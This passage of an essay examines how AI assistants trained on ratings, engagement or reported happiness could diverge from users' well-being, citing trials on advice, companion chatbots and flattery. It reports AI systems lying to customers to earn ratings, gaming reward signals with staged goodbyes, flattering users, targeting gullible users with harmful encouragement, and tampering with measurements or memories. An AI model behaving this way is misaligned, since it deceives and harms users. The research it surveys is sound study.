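Before a treatment, then, most people want less pain, which is consistent with total utility. They may also have wanted to avoid dreading ten hours of it. Afterwards they are much more divided, perhaps because the pain is over and only the memory remains. An AI that asked patients in advance would probably recommend the short treatment to nearly everyone. One that judged its advice by how patients felt about it later could be much more willing to recommend treatments whose pain patients forget.

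A second experiment, with 89 people, described only past treatment and let participants say they had no preference. Nearly half (47%) hoped for the remembered hour, a third for the forgotten ten hours, and the rest were indifferent. Of the 29 people who hoped for the forgotten pain, ten said their main reason was that pain they could not remember had, in some sense, not happened to them. Most of the 29 switched once the forgotten treatment was roughly twice as long, but about a quarter would not have switched even if it had lasted 100 hours.

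The experiments therefore do not support a general rule that people value memories above experiences. But they covered only pain, so people might still choose holidays mainly for the memories.

### Why Kahneman changed his mind

In *Happiness fast and slow?*, Frijters (2024) says Kahneman moved from total utility in 1997 to life satisfaction in 2018 partly because momentary measures failed to predict major decisions.

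Unemployment is the main example. A 2010 day-reconstruction study found that unemployed people were, on average, as happy during the day as people with jobs. They enjoyed each activity less, but did not spend time working, which people tend not to enjoy. Suppose an employed person spends eight hours at work at +1 and eight hours on other things at +3, while an unemployed person spends all 16 hours at +2. Both average +2. Yet unemployed people are often desperate to find work, and their life satisfaction is much lower than that of people with jobs.

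This is good evidence that life satisfaction captures something people want that momentary happiness misses. It does not refute the 1997 proposal, which already allowed for people choosing what does not feel best. Kahneman later gave more weight to what people want, which was a change in values as well as a response to evidence. He also thought reducing suffering was a much less controversial aim for society than making people happier.

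Frijters sees a danger in the new position. People keep revising the story of their lives, so a government would have to decide which version counts. It could also improve the stories by misleading people, and the deception would count as a harm only if it led to choices that made the stories worse. Momentary happiness has a similar weakness as a measure, since a comforting lie can feel good, but a government cannot remove last year's pain from the total by changing how people remember it.

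The economist Richard Layard and his colleagues defend using a single subjective measure. They argue that happiness is good in itself, whereas things like income matter because of their effect on it. They also argue that governments need a common unit so that a finance ministry can compare the benefits of a mental health service with those of a new road.

Benjamin and colleagues found that many people knowingly choose less happiness, which counts against the first argument as a description of what people want. The second argument is stronger, but it supports using a common unit, not happiness in particular. An index could provide that unit by multiplying the change in each aspect by its value from the 2025 study and adding the results. If a point of financial security is worth 8 and a point of life satisfaction 2, a programme that raises security by two points scores 16 and one that raises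 satisfaction by six points scores 12. The index would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice, and its values would hold only for small changes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects treating welfare as a sum of momentary pleasures, and thinks welfare economists do better to rely on preferences. The economist Adam Oliver, discussing Hausman's criticism, stresses the difference between experienced and remembered utility. This difference matters because someone could accept all of Hausman's objections to adding up moments and still want a doctor to consider how patients will remember a procedure.

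### From "people choose it" to "an AI should maximise it"

Even if everyone chose life satisfaction over momentary happiness, an AI should not necessarily maximise life satisfaction, because choices can rest on false beliefs. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial relied on a misleading memory, and according to *Policy insights from the new science of well being* (2020), large surveys show that what people expect to make them happy often does not.

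Asking both questions from the 2012 study would help an AI recognise such mistakes. Suppose a user wants to buy a larger house with a long commute and expects to be happier there. Their choice and their prediction agree, so if the AI has good evidence that people like this user end up less happy, it can correct the prediction. The user may then change their mind for their own reasons.

If a student chooses a practical career over a passion and already expects to be less happy, the AI has no mistaken forecast to correct. Steering the student towards the passion anyway would replace the student's aim with the AI's own, which is what people usually object to in paternalism. The objection holds even if the AI is right about which career would be more pleasant. Similarly, UCLA Anderson Review suggests that when people seem to make mistakes in studies of choice, scientists may have misunderstood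 what they want.

Some choices against one's own happiness come from temptation or pressure, and these don't deserve the same respect. Some of Benjamin and colleagues' questionnaires included a third question, which asked which option people would *want* themselves to choose. The answers might help identify such choices. For example, a smoker might choose the cigarette and wish they hadn't. An assistant could then reasonably offer firmer advice, ideally because the user had opted in to it beforehand.

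The objection that a measure is paternalistic is weaker when there is no individual choice to override. An unconscious patient cannot say which treatment they prefer, and a health budget cannot follow the separate wishes of a million people. An AI advising on these decisions has to use some measure. Stated preferences can give the people affected a say in what counts, provided the AI checks whether those preferences depend on mistaken forecasts and separates what people want for themselves from what they want for their children.

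## Trials of AI assistants: approval now and well-being later

AI assistants already learn from people's choices, but these choices are much smaller than a career or a place to live. When developers fit a reward model r to raters' picks between two answers, they typically assume that the chance of picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

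If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should pick A about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score would leave these chances unchanged, so the scores have no meaningful zero. They rank the two answers but don't show whether either one leaves the user better off than no conversation.

Each pick records decision utility over about a minute. The rater doesn't supply what is needed to measure hedonic balance, which includes how the user feels for the rest of the day and in the weeks after, or life satisfaction, which requires the user's judgment of their whole life. This matters little when someone asks for a summary or a piece of code, because they can check the result at once. Anderson and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal for advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where most of the consequences come later. The longer an outcome takes to arrive,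 the harder it is to tell which reply contributed to it, so developers fall back on early, plentiful signals. Retention targets and usage fees also reward companies for more conversation, even when less would be better for the user.

### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether such advice improves well-being. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults and had most of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

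Of those who had discussed a problem, 76% said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), presumably because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. By the second survey the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04).

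An assistant trained on people's mood at the end of a chat would therefore learn to steer them away from their problems. Based on these results, an assistant trained on their well-being a few weeks later would not learn to favor either topic.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and the hobby conversations also contained advice, so the results do not show how people would have fared without a chatbot. The conversations lasted only twenty minutes, and three weeks is too short to see the benefits of a career change. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and current assistants may well give better advice. Still, the narrow interval at the second survey is strong evidence against one such conversation having a lasting benefit that an ordinary chat does not.

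When the chatbot could read participants' earlier survey answers, 78% followed its advice, compared with 74% of those given impersonal advice, and their well-being at the second survey was 0.05 higher. But they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A single conversation may not reveal an effect that builds up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing feelings and claiming to have had life experiences. They controlled this with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that makes it warmer when added and colder when subtracted.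 Each person talked to one of five versions, about either personal matters or UK policy debates.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points out of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
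| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 |

People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. If both trends continued, the gap would close in a little over two more weeks. A developer who chose between the versions on first impressions would have overestimated the warmer one's advantage, but would still have picked the one that people found more engaging a month later.

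More seriously, people's enjoyment and their demand moved in different directions. Across all versions, sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. For the warmer versions, signs of decision utility therefore grew while experienced utility declined. Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Noisy ratings would put some people in that group by chance, so comparing the randomised groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking led to about one additional person in that group for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when they also talked about personal matters.

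Neither emotional nor social health differed detectably between the warm and cold versions. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. These results are compatible with the improvement in mood after each conversation. A lift of 2.5 points for an hour adds only 0.16 points to the average of a 16-hour day, which a questionnaire at the end of the month would hardly register. An AI that added up momentary happiness would have to count both this small benefit and the sadness at the end of each conversation.

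Companies can also record how long people talk, but this is harder to interpret than a rating. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4 minutes.

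After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people in the two voice groups finished slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.04 and 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But people who spent more time with any version finished lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain those changes. Rewarding an assistant for minutes of use would reward long conversations whether the assistant was helping the user or the user had nobody else to talk to.

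Ratings also change because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. People's ratings of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated use, although personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. A rise in ratings over several days is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has learned to serve someone better. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the well-being effects in the longer trials. They did not set out to measure how well people's lives were going.

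### Flattery and the people outside the conversation

The clearest conflict between ratings and consequences comes from research on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single encounter with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

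In an experiment reported in the 2025 preprint of the same name, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. Half talked to a version told to treat the user's actions as justified, and half to one told to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, the first group rated themselves more in the right than the second did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

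Part of this difference may come from the critical version, since people who are told that they behaved unacceptably may become unusually apologetic. Willingness to apologise also doesn't measure the user's own well-being. Someone who never apologises might feel fine, and much of the harm would fall on the friend or sister they quarrelled with, who doesn't rate the conversation. An AI that served both people would have to consider that harm even if its user was satisfied.

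*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or had none. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery may have smaller effects in ordinary use.

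People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood did not differ.

Satisfaction may have fallen because dinner with friends became less enjoyable, or because people enjoyed it as much as before but judged it by a higher standard, as the Tongan migrants apparently did when they rated their wealth. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their analysis, the drop was associated with a smaller gap between how well the chatbot and other people seemed to understand the participants. Sampling people's feelings during the dinners would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If only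 the standard had changed, total utility would be the same, but life satisfaction might still fall.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions for three turns each, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Fifty-five percent chose the flattering version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. A developer who let users pick their favourite would therefore tend to give them flattery, even if the users had tried the alternatives.

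### Asking again after the consequences

One remedy is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that early ratings depend on the user's forecast, which the assistant can influence. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on sale has a 10% chance of having it. A suitable purchase counts as +1 and an unsuitable one as −1. With honest information, she expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from buying it, so she doesn't. If the chatbot tells her that the television has 8K and she becomes 90% sure, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. She buys it and gives the chatbot a high rating, so training rewards the false claim.

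In the notation of Liang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the early and late ratings estimate two different averages of the customer's utility U:

- Foresight value = E[U], using the customer's beliefs after the conversation
- Hindsight value = E[U], using a simulator's beliefs about the world

The simulator gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K regardless of what the chatbot said. It then simulates the purchase and shows the rater the result, so lying about the television no longer improves the expected rating.

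Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on both kinds of rating, with a larger language model playing the customers. True utility was −1 if a customer bought an unsuitable item, 0 if they bought nothing, and, if they bought a suitable item, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. The researchers then tested the results on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

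| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them could not have noticed that one chatbot was misleading customers.

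Hindsight works well here because the consequence is a simple fact and people gave their second rating as soon as they learned it, so they did not have to rely on memory. Asking people later about an experience that was painful or lasted for days would reintroduce the errors of remembered utility seen in the cold-water experiment and the bicycle trip study. An assistant trained on those ratings would learn to arrange good endings and give too little weight to how long an unpleasant experience lasted.

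Luettgau and colleagues' trial included a delayed rating of this kind. At the second survey they asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the chatbot's advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and the gap was the same whether they had discussed a serious problem or a hobby. To answer accurately, participants needed to know how they would have felt without the advice. They may instead have assumed that advice they had bothered to follow must have helped. If so, an assistant could raise its delayed ratings by giving advice that is easy to follow, such as taking a short walk, whether or not the advice helped.

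Flattery creates a different problem because it can change the judgment people later use to assess the outcome. A chatbot might assure a man that he was right to exclude a friend from his wedding, and the friendship might then end. Asked six months later, he may say that the chatbot gave excellent advice and that he is better off without the friend. He has already experienced the bad consequence, but he interprets it through the belief that the chatbot strengthened. Liang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the customer's preferences stay fixed, which is much less reasonable for a quarrel than for screen resolution.

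The test also gave no further information to people who had bought nothing, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying an excellent television would not lose any points in the second rating. Ordinary life has the same gap, since people rarely find out how a job they turned down would have been. A simulator could estimate these missing outcomes, but an assistant could then gain by recommending whatever the simulator is too optimistic about. Keeping the simulator independent of the chatbot's claims stops those claims from biasing its estimates, but does not correct the simulator's own excess optimism.

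A delayed rating is clearly better than an immediate one when later facts can expose a false promise. To measure how an experience felt, it would be safer to ask people how they feel at several points during it and use the follow-up for questions with checkable answers, such as whether they returned the product or are still in the job.

### What the current proposals would measure

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. Users could ask it to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. They could overrule it or switch modes at any time, which partly answers the charge of paternalism.

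Follow-up surveys would go out days or weeks after a conversation. To compare groups of users, Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. For training, they mention lower regret, greater clarity and progress towards the user's goals. Their proposal is therefore closest to a mixture of life satisfaction, an objective list and judgments in hindsight. They regard momentary feeling as an incomplete guide, and neither questionnaire calculates a hedonic balance by adding up feelings over time.

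They describe three ways to turn these outcomes into training signals, at rising cost:

- Raters could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. This is cheap, but researchers would first have to check that the features predict later outcomes.
- A second model could forecast the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If its forecast of a good outcome rose from 40% to 55% after a reply, the reply would earn 0.15. These bonuses add up to the last forecast minus the first, so the assistant would gain nothing by merely prolonging the conversation.
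- Developers could compare whole conversations by how they turned out and reinforce the ones that led to less regret. This is the most direct method and the slowest, since someone has to wait for the outcomes.

The forecasting model makes feedback more frequent, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a good outcome. If the follow-up question measures the wrong thing, the model will predict the wrong thing too.

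Laukkonen and colleagues leave more of that decision to users. They object that most AI safety work aims to prevent bad behaviour, and that a system can pass every test for bad behaviour and still flatter or distract its users. They propose giving systems positive aims as well, and distinguish guidance a user has authorised from aims a company imposes. One user might authorise an assistant to hold them to a plan to drink less, while another might want it only to follow instructions. The assistant would then be measured by users' progress towards goals they endorse on reflection, which is a considered form of decision utility. This respects differences between people, but it gives developers no common unit for comparing two versions of an assistant. It also depends on people's goals remaining their own, and Kirk and colleagues found that a month of using a warm chatbot increased people's wish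 for more AI companionship.

The most elaborate scheme is in Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), *Optimising for Flourishing*, which divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Each part combines survey answers with other records, so that relational well-being includes both loneliness and volunteering. Flourishing is a weighted sum F of the six parts, and the value of a project is its Return on Flourishing:

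RoF = change in F / resources invested

This is an objective list. It includes both life satisfaction and happiness under emotional well-being, but has no rule for cases where they conflict.

In a weighted sum, a gain in one part can also mask a loss in another. With equal weights, an assistant that raised financial well-being by three points and lowered relational well-being by two would increase F by (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17, giving a positive return. Ruan and colleagues would add safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one part. They also point to a benchmark that scores AI models' answers by a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60. This increases the penalty for a loss but does not rule one out.

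Some of the records are ambiguous too, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. More visits to a counselling service could mean that people are more distressed or that they can finally get an appointment. An AI rewarded for fewer visits could reduce them by making appointments harder to book. F also adds up scores across the whole population. If those scores start at 0, saving anyone's life increases F, however bad that life is, which treats the bottom of the scale as the neutral point. Ruan and colleagues say that their measure is not ready to be a reward function, and it seems better suited to auditing an assistant than to training one.

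### Noise and privacy

Critics of such proposals doubt that anyone can measure long-term well-being precisely enough to use it. They are right about single conversations, because a person's life-satisfaction ratings vary a lot even when nothing in their life has changed. With the figures used earlier (a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6 between successive answers), the noise left after accounting for a person's previous answer is about 1.6 points. That is 16 times the effect of a conversation that raises satisfaction by 0.1 points, so one person's answer would be nearly worthless as a training signal.

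Comparing two versions of an assistant is much easier. With the same figures, a trial with about 4,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial before every major release. It would have to randomly assign volunteers to the versions, because people who choose a well-being mode probably differ from those who don't. It would also have to follow up with people who stop answering. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but far fewer people would answer an ordinary follow-up message, and those missing might be the ones the assistant had harmed.

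A large sample cannot remove errors that affect everyone in a group. If one version raises people's standards, as flattery may have done for friendships, their ratings could fall without any loss of enjoyment, and a trial of 4,000 people per version would measure that misleading difference very precisely. A trial should therefore ask people how they feel at sampled moments as well as how they rate their life as a whole. Each volunteer would need to answer only a few alerts, since three a day for two days would produce up to 24,000 reports per version from 4,000 people.

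One objection to follow-up surveys is that they could become a form of surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that the surveys should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, without anyone auditing it. Assistants also already hold a great deal of sensitive information. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, higher than any other sign of attachment measured.

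How much the follow-ups add to the privacy risk depends on how the company uses them. To compare two versions of the assistant, it needs only each volunteer's answers and a record of which version they used, so nobody has to read the conversations. To train the assistant on outcomes, the company has to link what someone confided about their marriage in March to how they felt in May. Some people would agree to that for a better assistant, but those with the most to hide, such as someone planning to leave a violent partner, would have good reason to refuse. The assistant would then be trained on less data from the people whom bad advice could harm most.

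## What an optimiser would do with each measure

The chatbots compared in the trials differed in warmth, memory or training, but they could only talk. An AI that could plan people's days, treat their illnesses or change what they want would have many more ways to raise a score, so the choice of measure would matter more, even if the AI could observe every feeling without error.

### Three days

Suppose an AI can give someone one of three days, each with 16 waking hours.

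| | Day A | Day B | Day C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 15 hours at +2, then one at −4 | 15 hours at −1, then one at +8 | 16 hours at +1 |
| Total utility | 26 | −7 | 16 |
| Hours feeling bad | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Peak-end score | −4 | 8 | 1 |

An AI that maximised total utility would choose Day A, and one that minimised the time people feel bad would choose Day C. One that maximised the peak-end score would choose Day B, which is slightly unpleasant until the last hour.

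Day A keeps the highest total unless an hour of displeasure counts more than 3.5 times as much as an equally intense hour of pleasure. Moving the neutral point doesn't change how equally long days rank by total, but it can reverse the ranking by bad hours. If neutral is really at +1.5 on this scale, every hour of Day C is slightly bad, and Day C goes from the fewest bad hours to the most.

The peak-end row extrapolates from experiments that mostly used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout. *Evaluating multiepisode events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009) studied how about 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark evaluated longer experiences made up of several episodes. It seems to be the source of the earlier finding that average feeling best predicts how people evaluate a whole day and that they largely ignore the end. Based on that finding, people would remember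 Day A, with an average of 1.6, as the best of the three. An AI with the peak-end formula built in would therefore choose Day B, while one that learned from people's evening ratings might well choose Day A.

Life satisfaction has no row because hourly feelings don't determine it. Someone might rate their life higher after Day A if the last hour was a painful conversation with their father that they had put off for years.

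Choosing among three given days is a weak form of optimisation. If the AI could design a day, it could give someone almost 16 hours at −7 followed by one minute at +8. That day would have the same peak-end score as Day B and a total of about −112.

### Producing pleasure directly

In a 2002 book, Bill Hibbard proposed programming superintelligent AI to maximise human happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) mentions a critic who asked what criterion the program would use to establish that its actions had produced more happiness.

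The program could satisfy any criterion by tampering with the measurement, for instance by overwriting everyone's recorded ratings with tens. AI researchers call this wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments from the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. The program could also leave the records alone and alter people's brains with electrodes or drugs.

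Overwriting the records is a failure on any theory of well-being, but the electrode is a failure only if hedonism is false. Sixteen hours at +10 would total 160, six times as much as Day A, and a hedonist who adds up moments has to count that as a large gain if it lasts and leaves nobody else worse off.

Most people reject this conclusion when they consider Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews studies in which 84% of participants refused his 1974 version, which offers two years at a time, and 71% refused a shorter description. Some refused for reasons other than valuing reality for its own sake. In the first study, about a third of those who refused had rejected the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, which is a moral reason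 rather than a judgment about their own welfare.

People also seem to prefer whichever situation they are already in. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already connected to the machine, only 13% chose to leave for reality. His samples were small, but a later study with a different design also found a weaker preference for reality. In that study, 55% of participants thought that a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine should choose the machine.

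This matters for an AI that checks its plans against people's preferences, because it could report that it had respected their wishes whether it asked them before or after connecting them. If it asked before, it would connect few people, but if it asked afterwards, it would probably find that most wanted to stay connected.

A drug is a more realistic option than a simulated world, and replacing the machine with a pill raised acceptance from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so it raises a different question, which is whether it is good to feel delighted when nothing delightful has happened. According to the article, it is also reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression to accept the machine. Relieving a patient's constant pain with a drug is not the failure Nozick had in mind, and an AI that refused to do so to avoid wireheading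 would be making a different mistake.

An AI could also stimulate the brain and produce hardly any pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the brain chemical dopamine drives "wanting" rather than liking. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate voluntarily, but they still showed the facial expressions of enjoyment when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Rats with raised dopamine worked harder for food without seeming to like it more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine in people, does not increase their ratings of pleasure.

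In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices had decision utility but no experienced utility that they could detect. This makes Parfit's imaginary drug, which creates a desire for itself without giving pleasure, more plausible than it sounds. The wireheaded rats may not have enjoyed themselves much either, since pressing a lever shows only that an animal wants to press it.

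An AI that inferred happiness from clicks, return visits or dopamine levels could fill people's lives with cravings. The word "utility" makes this easy to overlook. In an online discussion, the blogger Yvain argued that an option someone chooses has higher utility by definition, so an AI that maximises utility will serve wanting and not liking. A commenter objected that this confuses economists' utility with utilitarians' utility, and Yvain accepted the criticism. A developer who made the same mistake would build an AI that maximises what people choose while intending it to maximise their well-being.

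### Staged endings and altered memories

A live test at Meta shows how a system can learn the value of a good ending by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots trained partly on a model that predicted which replies would receive a heart from users. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one.

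The researchers then compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to people who had given no sign of leaving.

A heart records a reaction at the time, so this did not test memory. But the chatbot had not been told that endings mattered. It learned from a correlation in the data to produce the ending without the good conversation that used to come before it. An AI trained on evening ratings or holiday reviews could do the same if endings influence those ratings or reviews.

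It could also change the memories themselves. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) found that people who saw AI-edited versions of pictures reported 1.67 times as many false memories of the originals as the control group. Turning the edited images into AI-generated videos raised this to 2.05 times, or 4.6 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3. The experiment tested what people remembered seeing, not how pleasant they remembered an event being. Still, an assistant that manages someone's photographs could probably make a rainy, quarrelsome holiday seem better in retrospect than it was.

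Erasing a bad memory may be easier than improving it. Suppose a surgeon can give a patient either an anaesthetic that prevents pain or a drug that lets the patient feel everything and then forget it. Both could leave the patient with nothing unpleasant to remember, so an AI that scored only memories would have no reason to prefer the anaesthetic. But most people who imagined a future treatment preferred less pain, even if they would remember it.

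### Lowered hopes

Life satisfaction depends partly on what people hope for. As a rough model, suppose someone's rating is 10 minus the gap between the life they hope for and the life they have. A woman who hopes for a 9 and has a 5 gives her life a 6. If an AI helped her reach a 7, her rating would rise to 8. Her rating would also rise to 8 if the AI persuaded her to hope for only a 7, and a few weeks of persuasion would take much less effort than helping her start a new career.

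Lowering someone's hopes is not always wrong. A friend might gently tell a 35-year-old amateur that he will not become a professional footballer, and the amateur may be happier and freer for hearing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that the right objective for an assistant depends on what welfare is for a person who changes, and on which changes in their preferences are legitimate. Most earlier work tried to remove every incentive for an AI to influence people. That would protect the woman from manipulation, but it would also leave the AI little able to help the amateur footballer.

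One plausible test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Accurate information about a footballer's chances passes this test, but daily stories about people who are worse off, picked to make the woman feel lucky, probably fail it. The test doesn't settle every case, because her new hopes may lead her to approve of the method that gave them to her.

### Influencing the person who answers

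Any measure that relies on what people report gives an optimiser a reason to influence the people reporting. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the reactions of simulated users. The reward was the user's emotional state when the conversation ended. The researchers varied, from none to half, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

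The model was then tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers during training raised this figure by three to four points. Training without any validation-seekers left it almost unchanged.

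The model could still recognise who was at fault, but it had lowered its standard for approving of anyone. Zhang and colleagues established this by also measuring how often it approved of posters who were not at fault. Approval rose for both groups, and the model distinguished between them as well as before. The lower standard also applied to people who explicitly asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, so some users' desire for comfort had changed the answers given to others who asked for honesty. Approval of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made this request and by 13 when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain.

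Standard tests for flattery and empathy did not detect the change. The experiment used only one main model and one kind of simulated user. However, five of six usable models that other developers had trained for empathy were also more likely than their original versions to approve of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

When the model could see what each user wanted during training, it instead told nearly all the validation-seekers that they were not in the wrong, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with other people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found this kind of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their simulated therapy sessions, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use among gullible users, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved properly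 with the rest. Richer data about individuals, which any good measure of well-being needs, could therefore replace a small harm to everyone with a large harm to a few people who are hard to find.

Even accurate reports of momentary happiness can reward bad advice if the researcher stops asking too soon. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, which they call unrealistic, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did it had a good time and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

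Competition for approval can also encourage lies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in most comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, so training on approval doesn't always make a system less honest. The effect seems to depend on what the audience rewards.

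### Counting only the bad hours

An AI that minimised the time people feel bad would avoid some of these problems because it would have no reason to seek extreme pleasure. But this measure, like the U-index, does not account for how bad people feel, so the AI would choose half an hour of agony for a patient over four hours of slight nausea.

The measure also ignores any feeling above neutral. The AI would be indifferent between Day C and 16 hours of feeling nothing, and it would prefer those 16 hours to Day A. Heavy sedation would count as an excellent result. Across a population, the number of bad hours would also fall to zero if nobody were alive. Measuring the share of time people feel bad only partly fixes this, because adding a person whose share is above average still makes the figure worse.

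A developer would presumably notice that this formula favours an empty world and correct it. It would be harder to know what to do if an AI argued for the empty world.

### Metzinger's benevolent AI

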